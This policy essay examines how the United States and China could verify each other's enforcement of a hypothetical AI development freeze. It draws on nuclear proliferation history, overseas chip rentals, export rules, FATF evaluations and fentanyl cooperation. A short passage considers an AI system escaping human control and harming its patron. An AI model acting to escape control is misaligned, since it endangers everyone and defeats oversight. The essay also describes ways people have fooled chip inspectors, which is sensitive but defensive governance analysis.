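In the 1980s China helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and the United States chose not to stop it. China and Pakistan were both enemies of India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. According to a CIA estimate described in Pakistan Today's *China provided nuclear weapons designs to Pakistan*, China gave "verbal consent" in 1974 to help Pakistan towards a nuclear explosion, and made a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology. By 1983 the State Department believed that China had helped with the production of bomb material "and possibly also nuclear weapon design", as quoted in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

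Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, later said that a Pakistani military aircraft left the western Chinese city of Ürümqi in 1982 with a bomb design and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009) summarises the Washington Post's report of his account. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*, knew of no other case in which a nuclear power had given weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear country for military use.

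Khan is an imperfect witness, because Pakistan had put him under house arrest for selling nuclear technology and he had good reason to spread the blame. But American officials told the Post that they had known about the transfer for decades and had once raised it privately with the Chinese, who denied it. There is also physical evidence for the design, though not for the uranium. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group in Washington, published declassified records and commentary describing how British and American intelligence found Chinese-language material among the weapon designs that Pakistan had supplied to Libya.

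China got more from aiding Pakistan's nuclear weapons program than a stronger friend on India's border. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program*, a blog post that quotes a longer history, gives Khan's account. Once Pakistan could enrich its own uranium, it offered to return what China had supplied, but China told it to keep the uranium as thanks for Pakistani help with Chinese centrifuges. Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* also mentions reports from 1989 that China was preparing to test a Pakistani bomb at Lop Nur. Other countries might have mistaken such a test for a Chinese one.

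China was misleading the Americans, though it was not violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had not yet signed. In 1982 Chinese officials told them privately that China would not help any country develop nuclear weapons, but refused to give a clear answer about Pakistan. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in January 1984, and its premier made a public statement that month to settle American concerns. Washington wanted to sell China reactors and was keen to move on. But reports of Chinese help to Pakistan continued in 1989 and in 1992, the year China joined the treaty. In 1995 a Chinese firm sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium, and the National Security Archive suggests that the central government may not have controlled the sale. A partner in joint enforcement that found Chinese chips in a forbidden data centre would likewise struggle to tell whether the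 Chinese government had approved the supply or failed to prevent it.

The American case is different because Washington did oppose Pakistan's bomb. Carter cut off aid over the program in 1977 and again in 1979, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan the route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 his defence secretary, Harold Brown, told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that the United States had decided to set the nuclear issue aside. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Deng claimed that China opposed the program too, and advised Brown not to mention it to the Pakistanis. Four months earlier, an American arms control official had told a presidential advisory committee that he did not believe China was helping with the weapons.

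Under President Ronald Reagan, American officials collected proof that Pakistan was lying but kept sending it aid. In 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with intelligence that Pakistani agents were having bomb parts made abroad. Zia denied everything, and Walters concluded that he was either uninformed or the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met." That December Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his promises. From 1985 American law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device before it could receive aid. Reagan did so in 1986 and again in 1987, the year a court convicted a man of trying to buy supplies for Pakistan's enrichment plant. Washington did not let the issue threaten the aid until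 1990, after the Soviets had left Afghanistan.

At the same time, American diplomats were urging other countries not to sell Pakistan sensitive technology. Anyone who saw only that campaign would have thought the United States was enforcing the rules diligently. American officials believed, or said they believed, that closer ties would persuade Pakistan to hold back.

China was tempted to arm a friend against a common enemy, while the United States was tempted to look away because it had a more pressing need. The second temptation is probably the bigger problem for joint enforcement, since even a trustworthy state can give in to it. An American president who sincerely believed in an AI freeze might still shield a Gulf state from enforcement during a war with Iran, and a Chinese leader might do the same for Pakistan during a crisis with India.

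### What Washington suspects

No AI freeze exists yet, so neither government could have evaded one. But Chinese companies already do much of their most demanding work outside China. Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne, that the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier model. Data centres abroad have better chips. People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train their models on rented chips overseas and run the finished models at home. In the Malaysian state of Johor, a centre of this trade, customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and have now contracted for more than 2,300.

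A New York Times investigation counted 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. American banks, hedge funds and state pension managers had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with ties to China that build, supply or run such centres. A data centre in Johor might have a Malaysian landlord, American investors, Nvidia chips and a Chinese tenant, so it is not obvious whose client it would be.

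On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training a model on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around export controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools. Caijing explains that under the rules at the time, a Chinese company that rented chips abroad usually broke no law unless it was on a US sanctions list, used a shell company to deceive the provider, or smuggled the chips home. Moonshot then looked for capacity in Europe too. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, likewise called such rentals a loophole in American law.

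A new US rule meant to close the loophole took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from using "data centers in third countries" to get around its controls on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

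The rule covers some of the ways to disguise a customer. The limit applies to the combined chips of data centres that work together as one, so an operator can't stay under it by splitting the work between buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts out with permitted customers and later switches to Chinese ones. Centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because buyers might pass the chips on to China.

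As a result, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal that same week for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

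So there is good evidence that Chinese companies depend on foreign data centres. Chips have also been smuggled. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But these are businesses looking for chips they can't buy at home, and most of the renting was legal. It is reasonable to infer that Beijing would use the same data centres to hide a project it had promised to stop, because the buildings, contracts and middlemen are already in place, but these deals are only weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do under a freeze.

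### What Beijing could suspect

The United States has its own computing power abroad, and much of it will be in the Gulf. When Trump visited in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with more than twice the contracted capacity in Johor. OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate a one-gigawatt section of it called Stargate UAE. If Washington wanted to move forbidden work abroad, the campus would be a convenient place because American companies would run the machines and the Emirates rely on American chips and military protection.

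The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November 2026, the day the Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule and four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that wants to depend less on China for minerals, chips and other things AI needs. InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) ("Nine countries sign an agreement to protect AI technology from China") adds that they promised to better protect AI technology that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage.

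The declaration sets out principles and working groups, but has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, as 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) ("The United States and nine countries sign an AI supply-chain security declaration") points out. Still, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said the partners had agreed to share responsibility for securing these technologies and the infrastructure behind them. Suspicious Chinese officials might wonder whether the United States would act against an Emirati data centre that it had just promised to help protect.

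China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain". Neither accused the United States of planning to hide projects in the Gulf. The data-centre plans and the pact are public, but the suspicion that Washington would use them to cheat rests on even more inference than the American suspicion about South-East Asia. Chinese companies have at least used foreign data centres to get computing power that Washington wanted to deny them, while American companies have had no comparable limits to avoid.

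But the remote-access rule could worsen the suspicion. It exempts many sales to American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries if the seller reports them. Under a freeze, Chinese officials would want to know what those companies were doing with the chips.

### Would a client with advanced AI endanger its patron?

Perhaps neither power would be foolish enough to give a client frontier AI. The client might turn on its patron, sell the model to someone else, or lose control of it. The Soviet Union took a similar risk when it helped China work towards a nuclear bomb in the 1950s, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border.

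Pakistan's patrons did not act on similar warnings. Shultz worried in 1982 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with "unstable Arab countries". CIA officials warned that it would probably show China the radar in its new American fighter jets. Libya confirmed in 2003 that it had obtained Chinese design information from Khan's network, and American officials feared that Iran had received some too, according to the Deccan Herald. But a Libyan or Iranian bomb would have threatened the United States and its friends much more than China, and a patron can accept a lot of danger if most of it falls on its rival.

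A patron could also keep more control over AI than China had over the uranium it gave away, which makes arming a client look safer and so more tempting. The patron could let a client use a model without handing over the model itself, keep the chips in data centres run by its own companies, and cut off the service if the client misbehaved.

Loss of control is the exception, because an AI system that had escaped human control could harm the patron as easily as anyone else. This risk could deter a patron from arming a client if it thought such an accident was likely and the client was careless. It would do less to prevent covert outsourcing, because the patron's own engineers would run the project and the patron's leaders would presumably trust them to do so safely.

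## How could each side check that the other is really enforcing?

A government that worries its partner might shield client states or hide projects abroad has to check whether the partner is running forbidden AI projects (restraint) and whether it is trying hard to stop everyone else's (effort). A forbidden project needs chips, a building and a power supply, and an inspector might find any of them. Effort is harder to check, because an investigator who decides not to look into a friendly country's data centre leaves almost no evidence.

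Researchers have studied in detail how to check that a country is limiting its own AI work, but have mostly overlooked how to check that it is trying to enforce limits on others. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, but they say they did not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, let alone in other countries.

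### Checking restraint

Most plans start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Only a few factories make advanced chips, whereas a developer can spread one training run across many small sites. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any.

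Governments also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. Security features inside a chip could log its work. Devices on the cables could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Inspectors could then compare the data and the power readings with what the operator had declared. The other three methods are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

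Few of these methods were ready when these surveys came out. Scher and Thiergart thought inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in, but that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around the chip features and external devices until that research had made substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews take less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

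Engineers have since made progress on locating chips. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the delay before the chip responds sets a maximum distance between them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rough version has worked on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. An operator can still cheat by rerouting the signal, and the method doesn't work on a chip stored in a warehouse.

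Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the men allegedly sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

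Small hidden sites are the biggest gap in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, because it needs large and distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 would fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of sixteen unmonitored H100s, which is several hundred times lower than that estimate.

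### Why effort is harder to check

Economists call this a problem of hidden action. An insurer learns about a burglary but not how often the customer forgot to lock the door. Similarly, the number of forbidden projects a partner finds depends on its effort, on luck, and on how many offenders there are. If China reported no forbidden projects for a year in the countries it had agreed to watch, there might have been none, or its investigators might have searched hard and missed one, hardly searched, or found one and kept quiet.

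A year in which a partner finds no hidden projects is only weak evidence about how hard it is looking, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a hidden project exists in the partner's area in 20% of years. A diligent partner that detects 80% of such projects would find one in 16% of years (0.2 × 0.8), and a slack partner that detects 30% would find one in 6% (0.2 × 0.3). The diligent partner would therefore find nothing in 84% of years, and the slack one in 94%.

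Suppose the other government initially thinks its partner is equally likely to be slack or diligent. Each silent year multiplies the odds that the partner is slack by 0.94/0.84, or about 1.12. Five silent years multiply them by about 1.75, which raises the probability from 50% to only 64%. Reaching 95% would take about 26 silent years.

The table gives the probability of slackness after different kinds of evidence, starting from 50% each time.

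| Evidence | Probability that the partner is slack |
|---|---|
| One year without a find | 53% |
| Five years without a find | 64% |
| One year with a find | 27% |
| The partner misses one project that the other side knows about | 78% |
| The partner catches eight of ten test projects | 0.5% |

The real situation would be worse, because nobody would know how common hidden projects were. If they existed in only 5% of years, five silent years would raise the suspicion that the partner was slack to just 53%. Diligence may also deter offenders. If it cut hidden projects from 20% of years to 7.5%, the diligent partner would find something in 6% of years, as often as the slack one, and silence would not help distinguish the two.

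Tests work much better because the tester knows how many projects there are to find and doesn't have to wait years for one to appear. Each test project the partner catches multiplies the odds that the partner is diligent by 0.8/0.3, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. Eight catches and two misses would multiply the odds by about 209. Six catches and four misses would multiply them by only about 2.4, so the result could still be ambiguous.

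This calculation depends on the partner searching as hard for real projects as for test ones and reporting what it finds. These are generous assumptions, since a state shielding a client would do neither.

### Tests and tips

Rivals already accept some tests of this kind. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban, regularly sends laboratories samples that may contain traces of weapons-related chemicals and gives them 15 days to identify what is there. Laboratories must keep passing to stay on its approved list, which has included laboratories in both the United States and China. Undercover tests can also expose failures that ordinary records, such as the number of guns seized at airports, don't show. In 2015, American government testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

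The United States and China could agree to let each other send undercover buyers to try to get AI chips or rent computing power in the other's area. They could also adapt a check that Avellar and Grunewald propose, which would require chip owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If Washington named some chips in a country that China had agreed to watch, how quickly China handed them over would show whether it knew where they were.

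A good score on these tests would be better evidence that a partner can enforce the rules than that it will. China might catch every fake buyer and still leave a real project in Pakistan alone, because it gives up nothing by stopping a fake buyer. Testing would also show the partner what the tester thinks a hidden project looks like, and show the tester what the partner can't detect. A government planning to hide its own project in the partner's area would find those results very useful.

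Tips about real suspects avoid part of this problem. If American intelligence finds a suspicious data centre and tells Beijing, both governments know there is something to investigate, and Washington can watch how quickly China acts and how far it goes. Such a tip is also a better test of China's willingness to enforce, because the suspect may be a Chinese client and acting against it could harm China's own interests.

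But even an honest response can look bad afterwards. In March 2011 Russia's security service warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived near Boston. FBI agents interviewed him, found no link to terrorism and closed the case within months. They later asked the Russians for more information and got no answer. In April 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. The Russians had held back some of what they knew, but someone in Moscow might still have concluded that the Americans hadn't tried.

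A partner may also ignore a tip because it distrusts the sender. In 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Trump for a CIA warning that had helped stop an attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned of a possible attack on concerts in Moscow, and Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Three days after his remarks, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there. Putin had every reason to prevent that attack, so his failure to heed the warning doesn't show that he was indifferent to the threat.

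Sharing a tip gives away more secret information than running a test does, because the sender has to reveal what it knows and perhaps, indirectly, how it knows. A disloyal partner could pass the warning to the client, wait for the chips to be moved, and then quickly raid the empty building. So a fast response is reassuring only if the partner also finds something or lets the sender see how it searched.

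### Joint investigations and official records

Working on a case together lets each side watch the other's investigators. In October 2010 Russian drug-control officers joined American and Afghan forces in raiding drug laboratories in eastern Afghanistan and destroying nearly a tonne of heroin. Russia had complained for years that the Americans were doing too little about Afghan drugs, and the raid let its officers see some of the work for themselves. Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai, condemned the raid as a violation of sovereignty and said nobody had authorised the Russians to take part.

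In a joint investigation, each side can see how hard its partner works, but only on cases the partner is willing to share. The partner may handle cases involving its friends by itself, or not at all. The two teams would also learn each other's methods and perhaps the names of informants. These drawbacks would be smaller when the target is a criminal gang running a stolen model than when it is a government's data centre, so joint investigations should probably start with gangs.

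Staffing and budgets show whether a government could enforce the rules if it wanted to. Avellar and Grunewald find that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American chip controls, has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. They think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it in fiscal year 2027 would not fully solve the problem. A Chinese official could learn all this from public sources. It would be harder to learn what American intelligence agencies or their Chinese counterparts spend on looking for AI projects.

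Prosecutions reflect effort more closely, but they also rise when there are more offenders, and a government can easily inflate the total by charging small traders. A better measure would compare cases against its own clients with similar cases against everyone else, from the first report to the final sentence. That would require opening police and court files, including those from investigations that led to no charges. In their dispute over fentanyl, Washington and Beijing have already argued about what arrests and new rules prove.

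### Mutual evaluation

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has probably gone furthest in grading governments' enforcement. Both the United States and China are members. Experts, mostly officials from other governments, evaluate each country for the FATF. The country first hands over information about its laws, agencies and enforcement actions, and the experts then visit to question officials, police and banks. According to *FACT Sheets*, by the American campaign group the FACT Coalition, an evaluation usually takes more than a year, and each country has one roughly every six years.

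FATF grades a country's rules and results separately, and the two grades can be far apart. It checks whether the country's laws meet its 40 recommendations, and it rates how well the system works in 11 areas, such as investigating money launderers and confiscating their money. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reports FATF figures showing that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules but only 21% were effective. In September 2022 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan met 38 of the 40 recommendations but was at least moderately effective in only one of the 11 areas. The following month, FATF took Pakistan off its list of countries under increased monitoring because it had completed the action plan it had promised.

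The evaluators also ask other governments how well the country has answered their requests for help, which comes close to measuring its response to tips. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* says, "It is up to the country to demonstrate that it is taking effective action." This helps with hidden action, because the government that knows how hard it has tried has to produce the evidence. In an AI version, if China reported that it had found nothing, it would have to show where it had looked to get a good grade.

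FATF's latest evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, shows that it will criticise a powerful member. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes the evaluation at length. The United States did well in nine of the 11 areas but got the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, as it had in 2016. That weakness matters for AI too, because shell companies can be used to buy chips as well as to hide money.

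The ownership rating also shows how quickly a government can withdraw its effort. The United States began collecting owners' names in January 2024, and that year FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's grade for ownership rules from "Non Compliant" to "Largely Compliant". In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete information that Americans had already reported, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. Pycraft reports that the requirement now covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year instead of the 32 million companies originally planned. The evaluators concluded that the United States "did not demonstrate" that such narrow coverage matched the risks.

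The consequences are mild. The United States must report back on its progress and has three years to make the listed improvements, but FATF has not placed it under increased monitoring. In November the Treasury had announced the evaluation under a headline about FATF recognising the effectiveness of the American system. The headline was fair for most of the report, but it also shows how a government can advertise its good grades and leave out the bad ones.

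China's last FATF evaluation was in 2019, and FinIntegrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026) listed it among the countries expecting a visit in 2026. So both governments already let foreign officials assess some of their enforcement, which is a better precedent than anything in the AI talks so far.

The system would be difficult to copy for AI. Money laundering is common, so evaluators can examine hundreds of cases, but forbidden AI projects might be so rare that evaluators would have hardly any to examine. Banks also see most of the money that launderers move and can report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a company running chips in its own building may not go through any such intermediary. Much of the enforcement would also be intelligence work, and neither government would want to show its intelligence files to its rival's inspectors.

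The United States and China would also have to decide who does the evaluating. FATF can draw on officials from dozens of countries, and it kept operating after it suspended Russia in February 2023. A partnership of two would have only its own members' officials to draw on, and it could not continue if either member were suspended. Washington and Beijing could invite evaluators from other countries, but those countries would be third parties themselves, with their own reasons to want strict or lax enforcement.

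Slow evaluations would be another problem. FATF published its low rating 21 months after the Treasury first exempted American companies. Other countries knew about the exemption in the meantime because the Treasury had announced it. But a government could stop investigating a client's AI project without announcing it, and the client might finish training its model long before the next evaluation.

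## What does US–China cooperation on fentanyl show about judging a partner's effort?

Washington has spent years trying to judge how hard Beijing polices the private Chinese companies that sell ingredients for fentanyl. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 100 times as potent as morphine, became the leading cause of fatal overdoses in the United States, and most of its ingredients have come from China. The Chinese government is responsible for stopping these sales, but American officials see only part of what it does. This makes fentanyl a real case of hidden action, and there is a lot of evidence about it, from sales offers and arrests to monthly counts of deaths.

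### Cooperation that came and went

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) first named China as the main source of America's fentanyl in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control the drug more tightly, at the dinner in Buenos Aires where they also agreed on a truce in their trade war. China had been banning versions of fentanyl one at a time, so a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and stay within the law. On 1 May 2019 it began controlling all fentanyl-related substances as a class, which ended almost all direct shipments of them to the United States.

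The trade then moved to precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Chinese companies sold them to Mexican cartels, which made the drug and smuggled it into the United States. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* finds that most precursors come from China and India through Mexico's Pacific ports, especially Manzanillo. This made China's effort harder to judge. American customs officers could see for themselves that parcels of Chinese fentanyl had stopped arriving, but the precursors were landing in Mexico.

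On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Three days later China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields: illegal drugs, cross-border crime, legal help in criminal cases, the return of illegal migrants, and climate change. The United States had also put other goals ahead of drug control in 2020, when it placed a Chinese police forensic institute on a trade blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China complained that this hindered its work on fentanyl.

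Biden and Xi restarted the cooperation when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the United States took the institute off the blacklist. Within days China's drug control commission warned companies about selling chemicals that could end up in drugs. A joint working group met for the first time on 30 January 2024. China restricted three more fentanyl precursors from September 2024 and another two from July 2025, according to Liu (2026), *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony to a House subcommittee by a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations. The United Nations had already listed all five chemicals and China had a treaty duty to control them, so the restrictions weren't simply a favour to Washington.

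Trump preferred to put pressure on China, and in February 2025 he imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods because of fentanyl. He doubled it in March, then cut it back to 10% after meeting Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October. In November China began requiring permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. The US Supreme Court struck down the remaining tariff in February 2026. China added three chemicals to the list in May, shortly after Trump's visit to Beijing, and two more on 22 September, two days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). At that summit the Americans again asked China to restrict precursors, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026).

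### Rival accounts of China's effort

In April 2024 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a very critical account, *Select Committee Investigates*. Its investigators read Chinese government documents, collected more than 37,000 data points on companies selling drugs online, and posed as buyers. On just seven websites they found over 31,000 offers of chemicals with obvious links to drug trafficking. The sellers they contacted were eager to deal and showed no fear of the police.

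The committee also found that China gave tax rebates to companies exporting fentanyl materials, including substances that were illegal under Chinese law. Some of these companies had also received government grants. The Public's Radio reported that the rebates still seemed to be in place five months after Xi's promise to Biden. Worse for any partnership, the committee said Chinese security services had warned suspects when American investigators asked for help.

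Beijing gave its own account in March 2025, a month after the first tariff. *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, says the authorities had blocked or removed more than 140,000 illegal advertisements by June 2024 and had ordered 14 online platforms to fix their practices or close. It also says that the two governments had exchanged information more than 100 times since the start of 2024, and that China had found no case of anyone smuggling fentanyl-related substances abroad since the 2019 ban.

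Both accounts could be accurate, since China might have removed 140,000 advertisements and left 31,000 on seven sites. Nobody knows how many there were in total. The claim about smuggling is easier to believe because American agencies also say direct shipments have almost stopped. The white paper also says that no Chinese company has applied to export any of the five precursors Beijing had placed under control by then. This is harder to interpret, because the trade could have ended or the sellers might not have been asking for permission.

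American drug officials have judged China less harshly than the committee did. In its 2025 threat assessment, quoted in Dailyfly's *DEA Report Finds Fentanyl Purity Falling, But no Less Dangerous*, the DEA says that many Mexican fentanyl cooks were struggling to get key precursors. It also says that some Chinese suppliers were "wary of supplying controlled precursors" because they knew their government was tightening the rules. But in March 2026, US intelligence agencies still named China and India as the main sources of precursors, according to the Congressional Research Service. Liu notes that the State Department has no evidence that Beijing is deliberately directing drugs to the United States.

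### Did Chinese action reduce American deaths?

American overdose deaths fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, and to about 70,000 in 2025, according to provisional figures that Liu cites. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell by nearly half, from 72,776 in 2023 to about 38,000 in 2025. Overdose deaths fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties (Jennings 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

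Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science*, that the fentanyl trade suffered a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Petrova (2026) explains how they reached this conclusion in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*. If Chinese policing caused much of the disruption, it was one of the most successful pieces of US–China cooperation in decades.

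Dealers who run short of fentanyl tend to dilute it, and in DEA tests of seized powder, average purity fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024. The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. In July 2023, drug users on Reddit began complaining much more about a "drought."

They compared the United States with Canada to find out where the shortage started. Mexican cartels make most of the fentanyl sold in the United States, while Canadian gangs make their own, but both depend on Chinese chemicals. Deaths in Canada also began to fall in the second half of 2023, which trouble among the Mexican cartels or at the US border would not easily explain.

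The comparison with Canada is good evidence of a common cause, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government was responsible. Jonathan Caulkins, who co-wrote the study, told the Washington Examiner that perhaps "something happened in China, whether it was official action or otherwise" (Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*). The complaints about a drought also began four months before Biden and Xi restarted cooperation, so their agreement may have prolonged the shortage but cannot have started it. Beijing might have acted earlier, since its white paper mentions a police campaign in 2023 with extra inspections of exports. Or American prosecutors might have frightened other sellers by charging three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023.

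In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) retested the evidence on purity. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should also have risen while purity was rising, so they compared the DEA's national purity figures with death rates in four regions.

| Region | Change in fentanyl death rate, July 2022 to September 2023 (purity rose from 12.8% to 25.8%) | Change in fentanyl death rate, October 2023 to September 2024 (purity fell from 24.7% to 11.2%) |
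|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

While purity doubled, deaths fell everywhere except in the West. Dasgupta and colleagues also found that inflation and consumer confidence tracked overdose deaths more closely than purity did, though neither could plausibly cause an overdose. Many things rose and fell together after the pandemic, so a correlation is weak evidence of cause. The purity figures may also be skewed, because in 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily focused its testing on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer.

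This weakens the case for a supply shock but doesn't refute it. Each of the two periods covers only 12 or 15 months, so the statistical tests could easily have missed a real effect. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, which doesn't depend on DEA samples, found less fentanyl in the urine of people entering treatment in Chicago, a result consistent with a weaker supply. Other things probably helped reduce deaths too, including wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and fewer people starting to use opioids. A shortage probably saved some lives, but it is much less certain how much credit the Chinese government deserves for it.

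### Unwilling or unable?

China could have failed to stop precursor sales because it didn't want to or because it couldn't. The second is plausible even for such a powerful government. Many of the chemicals have ordinary uses in medicines, plastics or pesticides. When China restricts one, traffickers can switch to another, and a company that the police close can reopen under a new name. Local officials may also want to protect a business that brings in jobs and taxes.

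One way to tell the difference is to compare how a government treats similar offences that harm different people. The House committee found that Chinese censors blocked phrases used to sell drugs inside China, such as "fentanyl + cash on delivery", but had no such filters for drugs advertised to foreigners. That suggests China had the technology and chose not to use it. The tax rebates are weaker evidence of intent, because China refunds taxes on many kinds of exports, and one part of the bureaucracy may have kept paying rebates on products that another part had banned.

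China has also acted on tips about named suspects. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against the company Hubei Aoks and said that China had made arrests and dissolved the company. In May 2026 American officials told China about two suspects. By mid-August Chinese police had arrested 21 people, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). They also seized chemicals that were not on any control list, which was more than the law required.

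That second case involved ingredients for synthetic cannabis, not fentanyl. Some tips also take longer to produce results. Xinhua mentions two men whom a Chinese court convicted in August 2026 using information the DEA had supplied in 2023. A handful of successful cases, chosen for publicity, can't show how China handles the other tips. American officials presumably know how many tips they have sent and what happened to each one, and those figures would be far more useful than another list of arrests.

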